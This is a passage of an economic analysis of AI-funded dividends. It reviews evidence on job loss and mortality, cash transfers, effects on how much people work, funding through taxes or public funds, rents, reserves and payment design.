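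Later studies mostly agree, though the size of the effect varies. *Causally-informative analyses of the effect of job displacement* (Zellers, Azzi and colleagues, 2024) used records of 590,823 Finnish workers from the recession of the early 1990s. Those who lost their jobs in closures or mass layoffs had a 17% higher risk of death up to 2000, and a 9% higher risk over the whole period to 2020. Deaths from suicide, alcohol, accidents and violence rose early, while deaths from cancer and heart disease rose later. In China, where the government decided to lay off huge numbers of workers at state enterprises, *The Long-Term Effect of Job Loss on Mortality* (Song and Lim, 2020) estimated a 50% higher risk of death, with the greatest increase among people laid off in their thirties.

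AI could also eliminate the jobs that displaced people retrain for, so they could be laid off more than once. *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022* (Yu, Kezios and colleagues, 2025) found about 19 extra deaths a year per 10,000 Americans laid off once and 33 per 10,000 among those laid off more than once. Both estimates are very imprecise, and they include ordinary layoffs, which may be more common among people already in poor health.

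### How much of the harm comes from lost income

If lost income causes most of these deaths, a large enough dividend could prevent them. The men in Pennsylvania earned 15% to 20% less in the long run. Sullivan and von Wachter calculated that this loss could account for 50% to 75% of the lasting rise in mortality, and that less stable earnings could account for another 20% to 25%.

Those figures hold only if the correlation between earnings and mortality is causal, and the lottery evidence gives good reason to doubt that it is. Among Swedish lottery winners, the effect of wealth on deaths was less than a sixth of what the correlation predicted. If the same were true in Pennsylvania, lower earnings would explain only about a tenth of the rise in mortality. That is probably too low, because laid-off workers in the United States often lose their health insurance too, and because losing income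 may do more harm than gaining it does good. The true share could lie almost anywhere between a tenth and the original figures.

Brazil provides a more direct test, because some laid-off workers received cash and others did not. *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health* (Amorim, Britto and colleagues, 2024) found that mass layoffs increased men's risk of a hospital stay by 33% and their deaths by 23%. About half of this came from accidents and violence. The paper also compared men whose dismissal dates were just on either side of a cut-off for unemployment insurance. The insurance replaced about 81% of wages for three to five months and did not require people to look for work, so it was close to an unconditional cash transfer.

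Among men over 35, the money largely prevented the increase in hospital stays from accidents and violence during the first year. It had no clear effect on hospital stays or deaths from illness. Cash therefore prevented some of the harm but apparently not all of it. However, a few months of benefits may be too little to prevent heart disease, and a permanent payment could do more.

Lost income also doesn't explain why losing a job harms men more than women. Brazilian women's earnings fell by about as much as men's after a layoff, but their health did not noticeably worsen. *In Sickness and in Health*, by Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, reports 1,100 extra deaths for every 100,000 men who lost their jobs, 40% of them among the men's spouses, but no such effect when women lost theirs.

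### Retirement

Retired people don't work either, but they have an income and nobody expects them to look for a job. In Pennsylvania, layoffs had little effect on the mortality of men close to retirement age. This may be because they could call themselves retired, or because they had few years of earnings left to lose.

In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb tried to isolate the effect of being labelled unemployed by studying Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. These people became more satisfied with their lives, even though they had no job before or after. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied as before. Retirement does not give unemployed people colleagues or a daily routine, so the improvement probably came from no longer being seen as someone who ought to be working, and perhaps from a more secure income.

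Studies have found different effects of retirement on mortality. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore reported in 2018 that deaths among American men rise by about 2% at 62, the age when they can first claim a public pension and many stop working. But Hans Bloemen, Stefan Hochguertel and Jochem Zweerink found in 2017 that male Dutch civil servants who accepted an early retirement offer were less likely to die within five years.

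Results differ partly because ill people tend to retire early, which makes retirement look more harmful than it is unless researchers can correct for it. Retirement also affects people differently. A builder with a bad back gets relief from pain, while a teacher who loves her job may lose most of her social life. It also matters whether people choose when to leave or are pushed out, and how much income they have afterward. Americans who claim at 62 get a smaller pension for life, whereas the Dutch offer was generous.

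Even if retirees are happy, we can infer little from that about a 25-year-old who lives on a dividend. Retirees have decades of work to look back on, and other people consider their rest well earned.

### Meaning or stigma

Unemployment may be harmful because, as Jahoda argued, jobs provide things that people cannot easily get elsewhere. If so, a society without work would be unhappy however rich it was. Unemployed people may instead suffer because others look down on them and because they worry about the future. In that case, a permanent income for everyone would remove the insecurity, and the shame would fade once not working became normal.

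The difference between men and women fits the second explanation. A woman who loses her job also loses colleagues and a routine, but many societies judge men more harshly for not earning. This evidence is not decisive, because women may also have more to do at home. Andrew Clark reported in 2003 that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, were less unhappy if more people around them were also out of work. The Finnish basic income trial also offers weak support, because recipients felt better with about the same money but no duty to look for a job.

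But shame did not disappear in places where hardly anyone worked. Most of Marienthal was unemployed in the 1930s, and many residents still became apathetic. Nine in ten of the Rohingya refugees had not worked in the previous month, and a small job still improved their mental health. Both groups were poor and had grown up expecting men to provide for their families. Their experience suggests that this expectation can outlast the jobs by years, but it isn't evidence that the expectation would last for generations.

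The refugee trial supports parts of both explanations. Routine and social contact, two of the benefits on Jahoda's list, mattered less than expected, while feeling valuable to one's family mattered a good deal. A person could get that feeling from raising children, caring for a parent or running a football club. But the refugees could have started projects of their own before the trial, and few seem to have done so. Hussam and colleagues think that doing a task for an employer gives it a value it would otherwise lack. If so, people may need someone to rely on them, which a dividend would not provide.

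A job guarantee might replace what a lost job provided, but nobody has tested whether people still feel useful when they know a machine could do their work better. Nor has anyone given laid-off workers their full wage for life and compared them with similar workers who got new jobs at the same pay. Such a trial could show how much of the harm from losing a job money prevents among adults who have already had careers, but not how children would turn out if neither they nor anyone they knew expected to need a job.

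## What carries over to large, universal and permanent AI payments

An AI dividend could pay far more than past programmes, go to everyone and last for life. AI profits, rather than taxes on wages, might fund it, and it might arrive as employers need fewer workers. Some of these differences would probably make people work less than past recipients did, while others would make the lost work matter less.

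### Larger payments

The table uses two estimates of the marginal propensity to earn. OpenResearch recipients' own income fell by 16 cents per dollar received, and American lottery winners' household earnings fell by 50 cents. The percentages are for an adult who would otherwise earn $35,000 a year, about the average for lottery winners before they won.

| Payment per adult per year | Fall in earnings at 0.16 | Fall in earnings at 0.50 |
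|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 (0.5%) | $500 (1.4%) |
| $12,000 | $1,920 (5%) | $6,000 (17%) |
| $50,000 | $8,000 (23%) | $25,000 (71%) |

Couples would lose more than the lower estimate implies, because OpenResearch recipients' partners also worked less. Including partners raises that estimate to 28 cents per dollar paid, or $3,360 per adult at $12,000 a year.

Both estimates come mostly from payments worth roughly $8,000 to $12,000 a year, so the middle row is the most reliable. The straight-line projection fails at $50,000 because an adult who earns $20,000 cannot earn $25,000 less. If earnings fell by 50 cents for each dollar paid, this person's earnings would reach zero at a payment of $40,000, and a $35,000 earner's would reach zero at $70,000.

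Lottery winners of about $1 million are the closest comparison for the bottom row, because $1 million invested at 5% yields $50,000 a year. Golosov and colleagues found that among winners of more than $1 million, annual earnings fell by less than $1 per $100 won, which implies a fall of under $10,000 for a $1 million prize. The fall could be larger, because that group includes much bigger prizes, which lower the average rate. The Swedish rate gives a similar figure of $11,000. A fall of around $10,000 therefore fits the evidence better than one of $25,000.

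Larger payments should also do less good per dollar, since people meet their most urgent needs first. They could do more harm to the few people who spend heavily on drugs or gambling, but no study has included enough of these people to measure that harm.

### Payments to everyone, for life

The million-dollar winners lived among people who still had to work. If everyone received $50,000, people might cut back on work more than the winners did, because their neighbours would be cutting back too. In Dauphin, Calnitsky and Latner attributed about 30% of the fall in labour-market participation to neighbours also being eligible. If the same share applied to the OpenResearch response, paying everyone would raise it from 28 to 40 cents per dollar, but this estimate relies on data from one farming town in the 1970s.

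Paying everyone can also create jobs, because people spend more. Jones and Marinescu calculated that Alaskans' extra spending may have offset more than half of the expected fall in employment. But a restaurant with more customers needs to hire another waiter only if a machine can't do the work. The more capable AI becomes, the less we can count on spending from an AI dividend to create jobs.

A permanent payment would probably reduce work more than a three-year trial, because people could retire early or choose an easier career. The difference may be modest for people in mid-career, since OpenResearch recipients already spent the money much like ordinary income. There is almost no evidence about people who grow up expecting the payment. They might study less because they need a wage less, or study longer because they can afford to.

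### Who pays

A tax on wages gives people a second reason to work less. Golosov and his co-authors calculated what would happen if a tax on earnings paid for a basic income of $12,000 a year. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, average household earnings of roughly $50,000 would fall by more than $6,000, and the government would need a surcharge of about 27% on all households' earnings. A simplified version of the sum is:

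if nobody works less: $12,000 ÷ $50,000 = 24%

after earnings fall: $12,000 ÷ $44,000 ≈ 27%

The institute attributes 2.5 points of the surcharge to people working less. The $6,000 figure doesn't include how people would react to the surcharge itself. Someone who now keeps 75 cents of an extra dollar earned would keep only 48, which could discourage work. But a household earning $150,000 would pay about $40,000 and get $12,000 back, so it might work more to make up the loss.

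If AI profits fund the dividend, the wage surcharge disappears but the income effect remains. If earnings fall by 50 cents per dollar of dividend, a $12,000 dividend still reduces the average household's earnings by $6,000. The government also loses about $1,200 in ordinary tax on those earnings, so the dividend costs it about $13,200 per household.

Taxing AI companies may discourage investment. A one-time levy on shares, like the 50% tax in the Sanders bill, cannot discourage investments that companies have already made. But in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider such levies impractical, partly because a government that has taken shares once may do so again. They see more promise in public funds that use tax revenue to buy ownership stakes.

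### How much surplus there might be

Scenarios for the US economy in 2030 give a rough idea of which payments AI could fund. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, compares three levels of AI progress with an economy without AI. In the extreme scenario, output is 32% higher and total labour income is almost unchanged. Nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises 81%.

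Some of that income has to pay for the extra data centres, chips and machines, so not all of it is an AI surplus. The last column subtracts this cost, using the return that capital would earn without AI. Both dollar columns are rough calculations from the scenarios and divide the totals among about 270 million American adults.

| Scenario for 2030 | Increase in output | Extra capital income per adult | Surplus per adult, at most |
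|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% | $1,500 | $400 |
| Substantial | 8.3% | $9,200 | $2,500 |
| Extreme | 32.4% | $40,000 | $12,000 |

Even in the extreme scenario, $12,000 for every adult would use up the surplus, and $50,000 would cost more than all the extra capital income. Larger payments could become affordable within several more years, since output in that scenario grows 15% a year. The model also leaves out lasting monopoly profits, which could make the surplus larger.

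Heavy job losses would not guarantee a large surplus. Korinek, Jones and their co-authors also consider a scenario in which AI replaces many workers but does the work only moderately better than they did. If investment in new capital also responds slowly in that scenario, keeping office and professional workers' total income at its previous level would take 84% of the economy's gain.

In the extreme scenario, the same compensation would cost about 9% of output, slightly more than a $12,000 dividend for every adult would cost. The dividend would give the same sum to an engineer who had lost a $120,000 salary and to an electrician whose wages had risen by a third. If the aim is to protect people who lose their jobs during the transition, insurance that replaces part of their wages would protect them better for the same money.

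### What to tax as wages shrink

As long as people still do most of the spending, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes. An investor who lives on AI shares pays no wage tax but pays a consumption tax on every purchase. If the rate stays the same, the tax gives the investor no reason to spend now instead of saving.

A consumption tax also takes back part of the dividend. At a rate of 20%, a $12,000 payment buys $10,000 of goods. Someone who buys $500,000 of goods pays $100,000 in tax, so the combination still favours people who spend little. The United States is the only one of the 38 OECD countries without a national value-added tax, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), so it would have to create much of this system.

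Consumption taxes would raise too little if AI companies, or AI systems themselves, reinvested nearly everything they earned. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate is about 4% a year, the same as the rate at which people are assumed to discount the future. A higher tax would give people more now but leave less capital to produce income later. Under other plausible assumptions the best rate rises to 11%, so the model is more useful for explaining this trade-off than for choosing a rate.

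Economists disagree about which parts of AI to tax. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect software to become abundant and income to shift to scarce hardware such as chips and robots, so a "token tax" on the text and other output of AI models would matter less and less. Korinek and Lockwood agree that taxing hardware may eventually make sense, but they warn that taxing it too early would discourage useful investment.

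*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec et al., 2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. Korinek sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, but Anthropic says the taxes he and Lockwood propose studying would directly affect its revenue and profits.

### When AI can do the work

Suppose a translator gives up a day's work worth $200. Today, the economy loses a $200 translation. If AI can produce the same translation for $5, society loses only $5 of computing power, and the translator gains a free day. Growiec and colleagues expect wages in fully automated jobs to fall to the cost of having AI do the work, so the translator's pay would not stay at $200 for long.

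This changes how much a government can raise from wages. In a simple model, Korinek and Lockwood derive the maximum as a share of output:

maximum revenue = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is labour's share of national income, and ε is how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when labour earns 60% of income, and 37% when it earns 45%, as in the extreme scenario. If labour's share fell to 10%, the maximum would be less than 10% because there would be few wages left to tax. The tax rate needed to collect the maximum would rise from 77% to 95%, because discouraging work reduces output less when labour contributes little to it.

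Reduced work would still do harm in jobs that AI cannot do. In the extreme scenario, wages outside office and professional work are 34% higher than without AI because those workers have become scarce. If a dividend led care assistants and electricians to work one day less a week, patients and householders would wait longer. By reducing work, a dividend could therefore do more harm during a partial transition than today or after full automation.

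Payments could require work even when the work has little economic value. Korinek and Lockwood cite research that finds a case for this only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as a daily structure, or benefits for others, such as political stability. Most of the Rohingya refugees who had tried a small job were willing to continue it without pay, so they did not overlook its benefits. Their willingness supports offering people jobs more than it supports making payments depend on having one.

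### Rents and other prices

If AI makes food and clothes cheaper, a dividend will buy more of them, but it cannot give everyone a flat overlooking the park. If every household has more to spend, much of the extra money will go to the owners of such flats. The same is true of front-row seats and places at a famous school, which people value partly because others cannot have them.

Whether rents rise or fall depends on where the money comes from. The preliminary paper *Universal Basic Income and the City* (Esmkhani, Favilukis and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2021) modelled a payment of $5,000 a year to every household in the New York area. When higher income taxes paid for it, rents fell by about 3%, because residents as a whole worked less and had less to spend on housing. When the money came from outside the city, rents rose by about 1.7%.

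Widerquist makes a similar argument about taxes in *Will Basic Income Cause Rent to Increase?*. Everyone receives a basic income, but people who pay more in extra tax than they receive have less to spend on housing, so not all rents rise. This argument is less reassuring for a dividend from AI profits, because most households would end up with more money. In a city whose residents own few AI shares, the dividend would be much like money from outside the city.

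In the New York model, tenants keep most of the benefit even when the payments are funded with outside money. The median rent is about $2,430 a month, so a 1.7% rise costs a tenant roughly $500 a year, or a tenth of the $5,000 payment. But the model assumes that nobody moves in from other cities, and such moves would push rents up further. It also provides little evidence about payments of $50,000, which, unlike payments of $5,000, could create more demand for housing than builders can meet.

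The best real-world evidence, from Kenya, points in the same direction. Cash hardly changed the price of everyday goods there but seems to have raised land values. Few other programmes have paid enough people to affect prices. Phenomenal World describes plans to study inflation in Maricá, a Brazilian city that pays a partial basic income to 52,000 people, a third of its population.

AI could also increase the supply of housing. Robots might build homes more cheaply, and people who no longer commute could live where land is plentiful. Rents near city centres might fall. But cheaper construction would add few homes where planning rules prevent building, and data centres would compete with households for land and electricity. Care, teaching and other services that people want a human to provide could become more expensive too, because wages in those jobs would rise.

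A tax on the value of land could recover some of what landowners gain. Landlords cannot respond by supplying less land, so the tax does little to raise rents or discourage production. But it could not fund a large dividend alone. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that land and other natural resources earn less than 5% of national income. Taxing away all of that income would raise only about $5,000 a year per American adult.

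### When AI shares fall

Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholding as a form of insurance. The shares should pay most if AI transforms the economy, when wages are weakest. If AI disappoints, they earn little, but people keep their jobs.

The insurance fails if AI replaces workers but competition keeps AI companies' profits low. Lower prices would then pass much of the gain to customers, including people with no job. A fund holding only companies that make AI models would also miss out if profits moved to chips and robots, as Growiec and colleagues expect. Owning a broad mix of companies and property in many countries would be safer.

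Suppose a fund holds $240,000 per adult and pays out 5% a year, or $12,000. If its value halves and does not recover, the payment falls to $6,000 the following year. Basing payments on the fund's average value over five years would make the fall more gradual, with payments of $10,800, $9,600, $8,400 and $7,200 before they reach $6,000. But in the first of those years the fund would pay out 9% of its remaining value, which would shrink it further.

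A separate reserve of $24,000 per adult in safe bonds could instead keep the payment at $12,000 for four years. That would give households time to adjust, which matters because many OpenResearch recipients used their payments for higher rents and car loans. If the shares never recovered, the payment would still have to fall.

### People in other countries

Most people live in countries without a leading AI company. If AI replaces a call-centre worker in Manila, the profits may go to shareholders in California, and an American dividend would pay the worker nothing. Growiec and colleagues point out that when AI income flows abroad, incomes in the country it leaves can become more equal while the country becomes poorer.

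Governments can tax AI services where customers buy them, even if the companies are based elsewhere. One proposal would base each company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in the country. Another, which Anthropic describes, would allocate business taxes according to where customers live. These taxes are harder to avoid than a tax on capital, which companies can move abroad. But they would raise little in poor countries, which have few paying customers.

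A government with savings can also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's fund buys foreign shares. The poorest countries have little to invest and would depend on transfers from richer ones. The basic income in Kenya pays each adult $0.75 a day, or about $274 a year. Paying that much to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty would cost about $220 billion a year, which is 7% of the cost of paying every American adult $12,000.

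The case for sending some of the money abroad is strong, because the evidence that cash improves health and income is much stronger for poor countries. In Kenya, cash halved infant deaths among recipients, while $1,000 a month produced no clear improvement in Americans' physical health. But people in the poor countries studied could still use the cash to start a shop or find other work. Nobody has tested whether cash works as well in a country that is losing export jobs to AI.

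The main American proposals would pay Americans. Anthropic says its framework focuses on the United States but rests on principles that should apply globally, which it hopes to discuss with other governments.

### Design lessons

| Choice | What the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payment frequency | Monthly payments, with the option of a lump sum | Suggestive |
| Young adults | Regular income first, with large balances released in stages | Guesswork |
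| Predictability | A formula that raises payments at least in line with prices | Well supported |
| Individual or household | A separate payment to each adult | Suggestive |
| Cash or services | Cash in addition to health care and schools | Well supported |
| Reserves | Spending only lasting returns and saving for bad years | Well supported, except for the size of the reserve |

Lump sums helped Kenyan businesses most, while monthly payments did more to reduce depression. Cash has not clearly led people in rich countries to start businesses, so monthly payments seem a better default there. A person who needs to retrain or move could still choose a lump sum. Paying different people on different days might avoid a burst of substance abuse like the one after Alaska's dividend payments, though no one has tested this.

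No study compares the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' successive rules for releasing money to young adults. The choice of rule would matter more with an AI dividend. If a child's share of $12,000 a year were saved from birth, it would total $216,000 at 18, before investment returns. Releasing the money slowly limits the damage from one bad decision, but teenagers who expect it may still decide not to train for a job. Growiec and colleagues add that people should not be able to sell their stakes in a public fund, because ownership could then become concentrated again.

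Inflation cut the value of Iran's payment by 70% within seven years, and Alaska's dividend shrank after politicians stopped following the legal formula. Linking payments to prices prevents the first problem, but recipients would still fall behind in a booming economy. If average incomes doubled in five years, a payment that rose only with prices would be worth half as much relative to the average income. Linking it to AI profits would let recipients share in the boom but expose them to crashes. A guaranteed minimum that rises with prices, plus a bonus that depends on profits, might combine the advantages, but that mix is guesswork.

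Swedish lottery winners cut back on work more than their spouses did, so it matters which partner receives the money. Separate payments would give each partner some control, and a partner who left would keep receiving their own. The Swedish evidence does not show whether separate payments would make couples happier or safer.

Cash has been a poor substitute for public services in rich countries. It did not clearly improve children's school results in the American trials, and it raised spending on medical care far less than Medicaid does. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that American lottery winners became about 25% more likely to move in the year after a win, but on average they did not choose areas with less poverty or better opportunities, even when they had young children.

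Mongolia promised payments before it had the mining income to fund them, and Nauru kept spending as its phosphate ran out. Norway limits its spending to the return it expects from its fund, which has survived several stock-market crashes. A fund built on AI shares would probably need a larger reserve than one with a broad mix of assets. Any estimate of how much larger would be a guess, because many leading AI companies have no long record of profits to show how they might perform in a bad decade.
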